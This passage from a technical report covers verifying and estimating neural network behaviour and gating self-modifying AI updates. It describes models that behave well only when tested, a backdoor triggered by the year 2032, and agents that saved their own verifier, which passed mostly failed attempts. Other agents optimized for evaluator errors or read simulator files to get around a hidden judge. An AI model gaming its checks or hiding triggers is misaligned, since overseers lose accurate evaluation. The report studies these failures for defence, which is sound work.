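Noise is a problem partly because multiplying large matrices takes a lot of computation. A checker can instead compute a few random entries of the product. GPT-2 Small has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a table of how strongly a first-layer attention head links each token to every other has about 2.5 billion entries. Computing the whole table takes roughly 160 billion multiplications, while computing 300 random entries takes about 30 million. If all 300 are small, the checker can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the entries in the table are large.

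But 1% of this table is 25 million entries. We can still prove a bound on average accuracy by counting the affected inputs as failures, provided that the checker samples entries in proportion to how often the inputs use them. We can't prove that the network never produces a particular output, because an attacker may need only one large entry to cause it.

A method that Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s can check the whole table. Applied to a certificate, it would work like this:

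1. The prover multiplies the matrices out and gives the finished table to the checker as a hint.
2. The checker chooses a list of random whole numbers between one and a million.
3. It multiplies the list by the table, then separately passes the same list through the original matrices one at a time.
4. It accepts the table if the two results are identical.

If any entry of the table is wrong, the results agree with probability at most one in a million. For the Max-of-K attention table, the check would take about 10,000 multiplications instead of 260,000. The checker can then use the actual entries instead of a worst-case assumption about how the noise combines.

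The certificate then has a small chance of being wrong, which comes from the checker's random numbers and not from any assumption about the inputs or the weights. The checker must choose these numbers after the prover commits to the weights and the table, or a dishonest prover could design an error that passes. The arithmetic must also be exact, because rounding would make the results differ even for a correct table.

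Neither check works across a ReLU or a softmax. The checks can replace a chain of multiplications with one reliable table, but no single table can describe two matrices with a nonlinear step between them. They would therefore help most with networks like Max-of-K, and least with the deep, nonlinear models for which structureless noise is the biggest obstacle.

### Best guesses instead of guarantees

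Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case bounds with guarantees about typical cases. ARC goes further and gives up proof. It makes a best guess from whatever structure people have identified, and assumes by default that there is no other structure. ARC first called the result a heuristic explanation and now usually calls it a mechanistic estimate. For the sum of 10,000 terms with unrelated signs, the estimate is zero, give or take 0.1.

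The basic assumption is the presumption of independence, set out by Christiano, Neyman and Xu of ARC in 2022, which treats quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a program that flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once. If each condition holds for one input in a million and they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Detecting a probability that small by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ inputs, but estimating the three conditions separately takes only about three million. If the conditions always occurred together, however, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

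"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but ARC uses a fairly strict rule that an estimator must never assume unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. For example, suppose a rough analysis predicts that a network taking 20 binary digits has an average output of zero, but a researcher runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. A statistician would estimate the average to be about 1. A mechanistic estimator counts those 100 outputs and keeps its prediction of zero for the other million or so inputs, so its estimate is about 0.0001. The estimate can only move to 1 if the estimator is given an explanation of why the network outputs 1.

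This looks perverse when the sample is representative, but ARC wants the rule because a capable model might recognise a test and behave well only then. Good behaviour on a sample would then be weak evidence of good behaviour on other inputs. ARC makes an exception for facts about the world outside the model, such as how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework. It would learn these from data, since no analysis of the chatbot's weights can establish them. ARC treats the two differently because training may have shaped the model to look good to its developers, while nothing has shaped the data that way.

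### Surprise accounting

A proof's length and the tightness of its bound show how good an explanation it contains. Without a proof, ARC uses surprise accounting, which measures both sides in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise left over

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of one bit. The first term counts the choices in the explanation that happened to work out. The second measures how unlikely the network's behaviour still is, given the explanation.

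ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The upper and lower halves take the same inputs, and a final OR gate combines their outputs. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of inputs.

| What the explanation has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
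| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Also, every AND in one half is an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is like a coin flip, with a surprise of one bit. An OR gate outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs, so noticing it reduces the surprise of each output to log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to state and saves about 15, so it gains almost nothing by itself. But together with the swapped AND and OR gates, it shows that the lower half always computes the opposite of the upper half. If the upper half computed "a and b", for example, the lower half would compute "not a, or not b". One of the two is always true, so the output is always true.

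The last explanation is a proof, while the earlier ones are estimates. ARC built the circuit by choosing one half at random and negating it, so it knows there is probably nothing more to find. For a trained network, ARC compares the total surprise with the bits of optimization that went into selecting the weights. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. This also handles memorized facts sensibly, because a look-up table is good enough if no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

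### Competing with random sampling

Full understanding is a high standard, so ARC now mostly works on a more practical one, which it calls the matching sampling principle. Running a network on N random inputs and averaging the outputs gives an expected squared error of

variance of the output ÷ N.

The principle is a conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well with about the same amount of computation. For each set of weights, the estimator may use an explanation, or advice, that is at most about as long as the list of weights. The advice doesn't have to make sense to a person.

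As stated so far, the conjecture is trivial, because the advice could contain the answer. ARC therefore requires the same advice to work for a randomly chosen question about the network. The advice must also be possible to find, so under a stronger version of the principle, finding it takes at most about as much computation as training the network. Training the network and finding the advice would then take up to about twice as much computation as training alone.

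ARC aims only to match the accuracy of sampling because some behaviour has no explanation. Suppose an output depends on ten input bits in an otherwise random way. An estimator can do no better than work through the 1,024 combinations, and if there is time to check only half of them, it will be slightly more accurate than sampling. ARC expects to do much better than sampling on a trained network with a lot of structure.

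#### Wide networks with random weights

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) contains the strongest result so far. It presents a method that uses the weights of an untrained multilayer perceptron to estimate its average output over Gaussian inputs, without running the network.

The method describes the activations in each layer by statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones describe how much the activations vary and how they vary together, and higher-order ones measure departures from a bell curve. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and updates the cumulants after each matrix multiplication and nonlinear step. For instance, if a ReLU's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40.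 Tracking higher orders takes more computation but gives smaller errors in wide networks.

For a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error ε, Wu and colleagues proved that a network of width n takes

- sampling: about n²/ε² operations
- their method: about n/ε² operations.

The theorem covers polynomial activation functions and holds on average over random weights. In experiments with ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, the method was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons are based on the number of arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling because the team has not optimized the code.

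Random weights are the easiest case because they contain no learned structure, so the presumption of independence is nearly right. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would update the estimator's advice each time training changes the weights, so that it tracks the departures from a bell curve that training has made important. ARC has ideas for doing this but no working method.

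The method gets worse as networks get deeper, so even the base case is unfinished. ARC has therefore opened a public contest with at least $100,000 in prizes and no limit on entrants' use of language models. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second phase used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep and closed on 17 October 2026.

#### Estimating rare outputs

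The advantage over sampling matters most for very rare outputs, which random runs may never produce. Wu and colleagues tested their method on outputs above a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs. Its relative error stayed below 30% for probabilities as low as about one in 570,000. With the same amount of computation, sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about one in 5,695.

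ARC is interested in such small probabilities because of the danger that they can grow. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, imagines a model that checks whether the year is 2032 and behaves well until then. Bad behaviour is almost impossible in tests before 2032 but certain from then on. Testers could write fake news articles from 2032, but an intelligent model might notice a wrong detail and recognise the test. Estimating the probability from the model's internals is easier because it does not require an article that triggers the behaviour. If three neurons each check one detail and the model behaves badly when all three fire, an estimator can assign a probability to all three firing together.

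In practice, this is still hard for trained language models. Hilton described experiments on transformers with one to four layers, where the "catastrophe" was that one particular token, such as "tree", became the model's top choice. The chosen tokens had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use as much computation as about 100,000 runs of the model, while the true probabilities came from a billion runs.

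The best method tested that used the model's internals split each set of final activations into two parts and recombined the parts from different inputs, as if the two were independent. This turns n runs into n² artificial ones. The method did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the rare output more likely, then gives each one less weight to correct for this. Importance sampling treats the model largely as a black box, so it can miss a trigger that is hard to find by small changes to the input, such as one protected by a cryptographic hash.

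A low estimate is still not a ceiling, but it can tell developers where to look and give them something to train against.

### Networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of small networks for testing how far these methods extend to trained models. The largest network has 1,408 parameters. ARC has worked most on recurrent networks that read a list of random numbers and give the position of the second-largest one.

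| Parameters | Length of the list | Accuracy | ARC's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | all but about 1 in 13,000 | fully understood |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less understood |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | not understood |

The 10-parameter network is simple enough to analyse region by region. Its two hidden ReLUs divide the input plane into wedges, and within each wedge the difference between the two outputs is given by a linear formula. ARC checked the formulas and found that the network's mistakes come from a mismatch of about one part in 2,000 between two coefficients. From this, ARC calculated the error rate without running the network. ARC counts about 40 bits of surprise in the explanation, which plausibly matches the amount of optimization in the weights.

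The number of regions grows exponentially as the network processes more numbers. ARC could still handle the 32-parameter network by using approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases, and its estimate was about as efficient as sampling. ARC had to look for meaningful features in the 432-parameter network. One neuron stores approximately the largest number up to the previous step, and another stores how much the latest number exceeded it, so together they give the current maximum. Other neurons compute the maximum with one number left out, which gives the second-largest number when the one left out is the largest.

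ARC used the idea to build by hand a network that is 99% accurate. But this network has 22 hidden neurons and the trained one has 16, and ARC could not match most of the neurons between the two. It could make sense of five of the trained network's hidden neurons, but most of the other 11 have too many connections for the same approach. ARC also had no way to deal with the errors in its approximations, which grow larger for more complex neurons. Giving up guarantees has not removed these errors, which also make proofs looser.

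ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does, and would regard success as a major breakthrough. It had announced no solution on its blog by 12 November 2026. When ARC opened its contest on random networks, it still called good estimates for trained networks challenging "even for tiny models". Language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so a method that cannot explain a 432-parameter network has little chance of fully explaining a language model with billions of parameters.

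### When an estimate misses something

A bound proved without accounting for some structure in the network is looser but still true, while an estimate that leaves out the same structure can be badly wrong with nothing in the calculation to show it. This is a serious objection to relying on estimates for safety, because a hidden trigger is the kind of structure that nobody has pointed out.

ARC accepts that its assumptions can fail. In its example, an estimator has to work out what share of the numbers below 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. The estimator can assume that each number is equally likely to have an even or an odd number of prime factors, and that the results for different numbers are unrelated. No 19th-century mathematician could have proved either assumption. ARC replies that if one of them were false, there would be a reason, which someone could give to the estimator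 as advice. More generally, ARC expects every surprising regularity in a computation to have an explanation, an idea it calls the no-coincidence principle.

If that is right, every wrong estimate has a missing explanation that would correct it, but the estimate stays wrong until someone finds that explanation. Cryptography suggests that the search can be hopeless if it starts from the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs, and the same might be possible for a neural network.

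ARC's plan is therefore to watch all of training and record each piece of structure as it appears in the weights. This could work for a developer that builds the explanation alongside the model. It offers much less for a network whose training nobody recorded, such as one downloaded or received from another AI system. ARC has also not shown that the plan works in any simple case. In June 2026 an ARC researcher, giving a personal view, wrote that the team did not have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and that continued failure on simple examples would be a "huge red flag".

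## What can be certified when a system changes its own weights

Every bound and estimate so far applies to one fixed set of weights. A system that modifies itself needs a gate that accepts or rejects each proposed change. The strictest kind of gate accepts a change only with a proof that it helps. Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a system around this rule in *Gödel Machines* (2003), but no trained network of useful size works this way. Several theorems limit what gates can achieve, but most do not apply to a network of fixed size, where the main obstacle is that proofs take too much computation. Developers therefore rely on tests, which can give badly wrong results when the system influences them.

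### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine runs an ordinary program for its task while searching for a proof that it should rewrite its own code. Its initial software includes axioms that describe its hardware, its code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, typically the reward it can expect over its remaining lifetime. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber explains that the proof must show that making the rewrite now has higher expected utility than continuing to search for a better one. He therefore calls any such rewrite globally optimal. A rewrite may replace any part of the code, including the proof search.

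The axioms can include probabilities, so an unpredictable environment is not a problem in principle, but the proofs are hard to find. If the rewrite is a round of fine-tuning on a language model, the machine has to prove how the new weights change the model's answers to everything people will ask, what those answers lead to in the world, and how the change affects every later rewrite. The crosscoder work on TinyStories did not yield a useful bound on even the change in answers, though the model was very small. The effect on later rewrites is hard even to measure. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that the benchmark score of a coding agent that edits its own code does not match its potential for further improvement.

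If no proof turns up, the machine keeps running its original program. It never makes an unproved change, but it doesn't improve either.

### The Löbian obstacle

Even a system that is good at finding proofs has trouble approving a successor that will find its own proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in *Tiling Agents* (2013). LessWrong's page on the term defines tiling agents as agents that create similar or slightly better versions of themselves, which do the same in turn.

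Suppose an agent reasons in a formal system T. Its successor will also use T, and will act only after proving that the action is safe. The agent cannot foresee every action, so it needs a general argument:

1. The successor acts only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So everything the successor does is safe.

The agent cannot prove the second step. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only for statements S that T already proves. For example, if S is the false statement 0 = 1, proving this sentence amounts to proving that T contains no contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T can prove that only if it does contain one. The agent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system, but then each generation must use a weaker system than the one before.

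This obstacle applies to a weight update if the system has to trust proofs that its successor has not yet found, as it would if the new version could choose its own proof checker and certify later updates with it. The obstacle doesn't arise if a checker outside the system verifies a specific claim about specific new weights, such as "y is at most 1.5 for every x from −1 to 1". The proof then establishes the claim directly, and nobody has to show within T that everything T proves is true. People still have to trust the checker, as they already trust Lean's kernel. They can let the system replace the checker with a faster one, given a proof that the new checker accepts only what the old one would accept. But the system cannot justify moving to a stronger formal system by itself.

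### No gate accepts exactly the real improvements

A gate that demands proofs rejects improvements that nobody can prove. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that, for programs in general, no gate that always finishes running can accept every real improvement and nothing else. They use a very simple score, which is 1 if a program eventually outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise.

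Let p be a program that outputs 0, so that its score is 0, and suppose that a perfect gate exists. Someone can then write a program q that works as follows:

1. Run the gate on the proposal to replace p with q.
2. If the gate accepts, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects, output 1.

By Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computation, a program can refer to its own code in this way. If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0 and is not an improvement. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1 and the gate has missed an improvement. The gate is wrong in both cases, so it is not perfect.

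The argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program can score higher than another. Adding randomness does not help. If a random gate were wrong at most a third of the time, another program could act as a perfect gate by trying all of the random gate's possible coin flips and taking the majority answer. Hiding the gate's code makes q harder to write, but q still exists. The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a person.

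The theorem also allows gates that make only one kind of mistake. A gate that requires a proof, like the Gödel machine, never accepts a false improvement if its axioms are true, but Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many real ones. One reason is that a new program may be better only because the old one runs forever without producing an answer, and no proof system can identify every program that runs forever.

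This impossibility does not apply to a network of fixed size with a limited input length. Such a network finishes after a known number of steps and has finitely many possible inputs, so one could in principle answer any question about its outputs by brute force. It also cannot serve as q, because it can't run a gate that takes more computation than the network itself. For a similarly bounded setting, Moser and colleagues prove that a gate that limits how long each candidate may run and how many candidates it considers can always find an improvement if one exists within those limits. The impossibility applies again to an agent that uses a network to write and run code with no time limit.

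Even with time limits, a series of correct decisions can lead to a bad result. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks and counts only answers that arrive in time. The first version of a system solves all ten, but too slowly, so it scores 0. Each update makes the system fast on one task and unable to do another. After five updates, the system scores 5 but can solve only five of the ten tasks. Every update met the specification, and only a test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

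### Bounded risk and unlimited change

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, considers gates that may make mistakes but have to work indefinitely. Let uₙ be the chance that the gate accepts the nth change if it is unsafe, and sₙ the chance that it accepts the change if it is safe. Scrivens requires that

u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + … is finite, and
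s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + … is infinite.

The first condition limits the expected number of unsafe changes the gate accepts over its lifetime. The second excludes gates that eventually stop accepting any changes.

Suppose the gate is a classifier that sees only a few measured features of each change, and safe and unsafe changes overlap on those features. Scrivens shows that

sₙ ≤ C × uₙ^β,

where C and β depend on the overlap and β is less than 1. If uₙ shrinks like 1/n² or any other power of 1/n above the first, and the overlap is substantial enough, both conditions cannot hold. The cost is already severe for a finite number of changes. Suppose the features of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves one standard deviation apart, and the gate has to judge a million changes with a total risk of 1. It can give each unsafe change only a one-in-a-million chance of passing, and then it accepts only about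 87 of a million safe changes. A gate that recognised half of the safe changes without error would accept 500,000.

The impossibility result does not hold if uₙ shrinks more slowly, for instance like 1/(n ln² n). A classifier can then meet both conditions, although it will still accept very few changes. The result also fails if some feature separates even a fraction of the safe changes from all the unsafe ones.

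Scrivens's constructive result relies on such a feature, the distance from the old weights. Suppose someone has proved that the old weights are safe by a margin m, and that moving the weights by a distance d changes the safety measure by at most L × d. All weights within a distance of m/L are then safe, and a gate that accepts only those never accepts an unsafe change. The guarantee comes from the proved connection between the measured feature and safety. A classifier that measured the distance would therefore do equally well, although Scrivens presents the result as a contrast between classifying and verifying.

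The test on a language model falls short of such a proof because L was estimated from random probes, then multiplied by five as a precaution. Scrivens has analytical bounds only for up to 17,408 weights, and this test changed 147,456 weights that had been added to GPT-2 for fine-tuning. "Safe" meant a perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) below 32.6, twice the value after fine-tuning. All 50 random changes inside the permitted distance were safe, but so were 92 of 100 outside it. Inside that distance, perplexity rose by no more than about 0.05, so on this measure the gate accepted changes that made almost no difference.

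This approach gives unlimited changes without ensuring unlimited improvement, because the second condition covers only the number of accepted changes, not how much they help. A system could keep accepting changes forever without moving far from its original weights. To move further, it needs a proof that some new set of weights is safe, which it could get, for example, by rerunning a circuit-based proof on them.

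### Learning needs a limit on flexibility

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies whether a system that changes its own design can still learn from a limited amount of data. Its example is a system that sorts numbers into two classes by the sign of a polynomial, and raises the polynomial's degree whenever this helps it fit the data. Without a limit on the degree, the system can eventually fit any set of labels, even random ones, so a good fit no longer shows that it will classify new numbers correctly.

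The VC dimension measures the flexibility of a family of functions as the largest number of examples the family can label in every possible way. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying system keeps the usual learning guarantees for every data distribution if and only if the family of all functions it could reach has a finite VC dimension.

Wang and colleagues propose a gate that accepts a change only if it meets two conditions. The new version must stay within a family of models of limited flexibility, fixed in advance, and it must beat the old version on separate validation data by more than the possible measurement error plus a margin. With high probability, every accepted change is then a real improvement by at least that margin. This also limits the number of accepted changes, so a system that starts with an error rate of 20% and uses a margin of one percentage point can make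 at most 20. The guarantee assumes that the data always come from the same distribution and that the system cannot weaken the gate. If the system may change the gate, those changes need a gate too, and Wang and colleagues do not claim to have solved this regress.

A network that changes only its weights always has a finite VC dimension. With a billion 16-bit weights, it has at most 2 to the power of 16 billion versions, so its VC dimension is at most 16 billion. A limit this high is of little use because the possible measurement error is roughly proportional to the square root of (VC dimension ÷ number of examples). Guaranteeing measurements to within one percentage point for every version at once could therefore take more than a hundred trillion examples.

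### Where the frontier lies for one finite network

| Result | When it applies | A network of fixed size that changes its weights |
|---|---|---|
| Löbian obstacle | A system has to trust everything its successor will prove | Does not apply if an outside checker verifies each new set of weights |
| No perfect gate (Moser and colleagues) | Candidates can run without a time limit | Does not apply, because brute force could decide every case |
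| Limits on classifiers (Scrivens) | Safe and unsafe changes overlap on the features that the gate measures | Can limit gates based on tests over a long series of changes, but not gates based on proofs |
| Bounded flexibility (Wang and colleagues) | The system can reach ever more flexible designs | The condition holds, but the resulting guarantee is too weak to be useful |

None of these theorems rules out certifying a fixed-size network again after an update. The obstacle is computation, so without circuits, what can be certified is roughly what today's verifiers can handle. The tools that settled the ACAS Xu problems within two minutes each could settle them again after every update to those networks. For an image classifier, they could recheck robustness around one photograph at a time. If someone has proved a useful value for L, a small update to verified weights may need only a check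 of how far the weights moved. Today's verifiers can't certify the general behaviour of a language model, so a gate on its updates has to rely on tests.

### Statistical gates

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test. A new version has to beat the current one on fresh examples, and the test limits the total chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement. An ordinary test with a 5% error rate cannot do this over a long run. If a system proposes 100 useless changes and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a more than 99% chance that at least one passes.

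The solution is to divide a single error budget among all the tests. With a total budget of 5%, test number k may have an error rate of

αₖ = 0.05 / (k × (k + 1)).

The first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83%, the third 0.42% and the tenth 0.045%. These shares never add up to more than 5%, however many tests follow.

Later tests need more data because they are stricter. By Wu and colleagues' formula, about 236,000 examples are enough for a 90% chance of recognising a one-percentage-point improvement in the first test, and about 502,000 are enough in the hundredth. If the data is capped, the gate misses more improvements instead. With at most 512 examples, the chance of recognising an average gain of 0.1 per example was 29% at an error rate of 5%, but less than 5% at the rate for the tenth test.

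Wu and colleagues also ran the gate in a loop that updates the weights of an image classifier. In each round, the loop trained three new versions at different learning rates and picked the one that did best on a set of development images. The gate then compared it with the current version on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of images. In the first round, only the new version was right on 3,941 draws, and only the current version was right on 954. The gate installed the new version, and accuracy on a third set of images rose from 65% to 77%. In the second round, those counts were 401 and 405, so the gate rejected the new version. This shows that the procedure works from start to finish, but two tests cannot show that its error rate stays low over a long run.

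The guarantee covers only the average score on a fixed kind of test, so an accepted update could still make a rare disaster more likely or remove a whole ability. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) shows how an ability can be lost even when a gate checks every category of task. If each update may lower any category by up to two points compared with the current version, twenty updates could take 40 points off one category while the average rises. Comparing every new version with the original prevents such losses from accumulating. In the paper's experiments with a language model that edits prompts rather than weights, 13 of 30 runs lost a category at some point when the gate had no fixed version to compare against, and none of 30 did when it had one.

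Limiting what the system can change also reduces the risk. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) freezes a language model and allows changes only to a small steering adapter and the surrounding software. Each change has to pass a test that draws on a fixed error budget. However, the test can only select among behaviours that the frozen model already produces.

### A robot that updates its own weights

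*Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) describes a robot system that uses data from its own deployment to fine-tune the network that controls its movements. The new network runs for a trial period while the system compares its success rate with the old network's recent rate. The system also checks whether the new network has become worse at skills that earlier updates added. Because the robot can complete a task using another method after the new network fails, a language model reviews the logs and images to see what each attempt at a target skill achieved. If the new network does not pass, the system restores the old one.

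Checks like these can improve results. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Robo-COP system reached 73.8% success in simulation when it adopted only verified improvements, compared with 65.8% when it fine-tuned on a fixed schedule. But a check can be too strict. In a synthetic experiment cited in the paper, a cautious check accepted no updates, while one with a more efficient test accepted 31.6% of the same updates. In separate runs, accepting every update led to better learning than using either check.

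### When the test itself is wrong

A statistical guarantee is useless if the gate counts failures as successes. In *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents write control programs for robots and save useful routines for later tasks. In one simulated run, an agent practising without an outside judge saved its own program for checking success. This verifier later marked 699 attempts as successful, but 91% of them had failed. The run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, while two sibling runs without the verifier reached 15.5% and 23.6%. These agents changed programs, not weights, but a system fine-tuned on the same 699 attempts would have trained mostly on failures.

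*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with automatic verifiers, reports that how often a verifier is wrong matters less than whether the system can find and repeat the error. Random errors mostly slow learning, while false approvals that a system can exploit can make learning stall or collapse. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) describes 123 rounds in which an agent developed robot skills in simulation. Changes kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the target task, partly because the agent was optimizing for the evaluator's errors.

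*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) explains how updating a verifier can make it worse at detecting failures. Suppose a robot has to grip an object firmly and put it in the right place, and a verifier checks only the grip. Once the robot grips well, nearly all of its remaining failures are misplaced objects. The verifier's scores then agree less well with overall success, although the verifier has not changed. If a developer responds by retraining the verifier on recent attempts, the new training data contain almost no bad grips, and the verifier can lose the ability to detect them. It could then pass a later update that damages the robot's grip.

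The system therefore must not be able to rewrite the judge, and the judge's tests must include failures that the system no longer makes. Restricting access is difficult. Wang, Li and colleagues graded the final robot programs with a separate judge whose test conditions and grading rules were meant to be inaccessible to the agents, but some agents still got around it, for example by reading the shapes of objects from the simulator's files.

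## Re-certifying a network after an update, using its circuit

A gate that accepts only proven changes needs a new proof for every update, so the proofs have to be short and someone has to keep supplying them. The theorem that Gross and colleagues proved for the largest-number task removes most of the work of supplying them. Their argument Q shows that, for any weights W, the program C returns a lower bound on the accuracy of the network with those weights. Q stays valid when an update changes W, so certifying the new version only requires running C again.

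### One argument for every version

The three-unit network from the start is small enough to show this in full. Suppose that updates can change its output weights, originally 1, 1 and 0.2, to any numbers p, q and r:

y = p × a + q × b + r × c

The specification is still that y is at most 1.5 for every x from −1 to 1. At least one of a and b is always zero and neither exceeds 1, so together they add at most the larger of p and q, or nothing if both are negative. The unit c stays between 0 and 1, so it adds at most r, or nothing if r is negative. This argument works for all values of p, q and r, and it gives the bound program

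C(p, q, r) = max(p, q, 0) + max(r, 0).

For the original weights, C returns 1.2. For four possible updates, it returns the following:

| New weights p, q, r | Bound from C | True maximum of y | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1, 0.95, 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | accept |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 | accept |
| 1.4, 1, 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | reject |
| 0.9, 1.4, 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | reject |

In the last row, C adds b's maximum contribution, at x = −1, to c's maximum contribution, at x = 1. No single input produces both maxima, so the bound is too high and the gate rejects a network that meets the specification. The gate cannot accept a network that violates the specification, because C never returns less than the true maximum.

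### What the rerun saves on the largest-number task

With sequences of four numbers, brute force takes about 2⁴⁷ operations and the cubic proof about 2²⁵. The computation needed to certify one version by brute force would re-certify about four million versions with the cubic program.

Gross and colleagues ran C on their 151 separately trained networks, which is the closest they came to testing a series of updates to one network. The weights of any two of these networks differ far more than those of one network before and after a small update, though the mechanism is much the same. The cubic bound averaged 95.31% across the networks, with a standard deviation of 0.87 percentage points.

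A gate's threshold has to suit the accuracy that C can prove, which may be well below the network's actual accuracy. On these figures, nearly all of the 151 networks would pass a gate that required a certified accuracy of 90%. At 95%, more than a third would fail (assuming that the bounds follow a bell curve), and at 99% practically none would pass, although the networks are about 99.9% accurate.

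For the same reason, such a gate can enforce a minimum but can rarely prove an improvement. If the old version is 99.9% accurate, proving that the new one is better would require C to return more than 99.9% for it, and the cubic program returns far less. A Gödel machine would reject all of these updates. A developer using the circuit would have to judge from tests whether an update is worth having, and use the proof only to check that accuracy has not fallen below the minimum.

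The bound can also collapse because an update changes the mechanism. The ρ-set proof, for example, certified close to 100% accuracy for about half of the networks that combine rearrangements and 0% for most of the others, though all of them were always right. If an update moved a network from the first group to the second, the gate would reject a good update, but it would not certify anything false.

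### A gate built around the bound program

No existing system works this way, but the results so far are enough to sketch one:

1. People fix the specification, including the inputs it covers, before the system proposes any change. The system cannot edit it.

2. Someone describes the circuit and uses it to write the program C and the argument Q. A proof assistant checks once that Q holds for all weights of that design.

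3. For each proposed update, C runs on the new weights, on a computer that the system does not control.

4. The gate accepts the update if the bound, minus an allowance for rounding errors, reaches the threshold. It then publishes a commitment to the new weights, so that the certificate applies to them and to no others.

5. If the bound falls short, the old weights stay in use while the gate tries something more expensive.

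For the largest-number network, the fifth step could have several stages. The gate could start with a sub-cubic program. If the bound is too low, the gate could run the cubic program, and then run the network itself on every sequence that the cubic program failed to cover, which gives the exact accuracy. For a larger network, this last stage would be infeasible. The remaining options would be to find a new interpretation or to accept the update on tests alone, and in the second case the record should show that the new version has no certificate.

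Some of the programs also rely on hints, such as the table of gaps in the sub-cubic proofs. An update can make these hints out of date, but C verifies each hint before using it, so a poor hint only loosens the bound.

Scrivens calls a gate sound if every change it accepts is safe. With "safe" defined as meeting the specification, this gate is sound if Q is right and the computer runs C correctly. Soundness doesn't depend on how well the circuit describes the new weights, because C returns a low number if the circuit describes them badly.

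### Who supplies a new interpretation

When the mechanism changes, rerunning C is no longer enough. A researcher, an automated interpretability tool, or the system that proposed the update has to find out how the new weights work and write a new program and a new argument for the same specification.

The gate doesn't depend on any of them being right or honest. The proof assistant checks the new argument, and then the new program runs on the new weights. If the explanation is mistaken or dishonest, either the proof assistant rejects the argument or the program returns a bound too low to be useful. The gate must also confirm that the theorem is about the original specification and that its proof adds no axioms, since an untrusted author could otherwise prove something easier. With that precaution, even a system with an incentive to get its update accepted can write the explanation.

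Language models have made formal proofs much less laborious to write, so the slow part would probably be finding the circuit. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) describes a way to start before fine-tuning, by predicting from the weights which components will matter afterwards. On four interpretability tasks with the language model Mistral-7B, its predictions overlapped more with the fully fine-tuned model's circuit than did those of methods that use only the model's initial state. A wrong prediction would not invalidate the certificate, because the proof's author would use it only to decide where to look first.

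Developers could also restrict which weights an update changes. *Constructive Circuit Amplification* (2025) finds the components behind correct mathematical reasoning in a language model and trains only those. If an update doesn't change most of the weights, C can reuse whatever it computed from them last time, and anyone who has to write a new interpretation knows which parts of the network might have changed.

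### Whether circuits survive training

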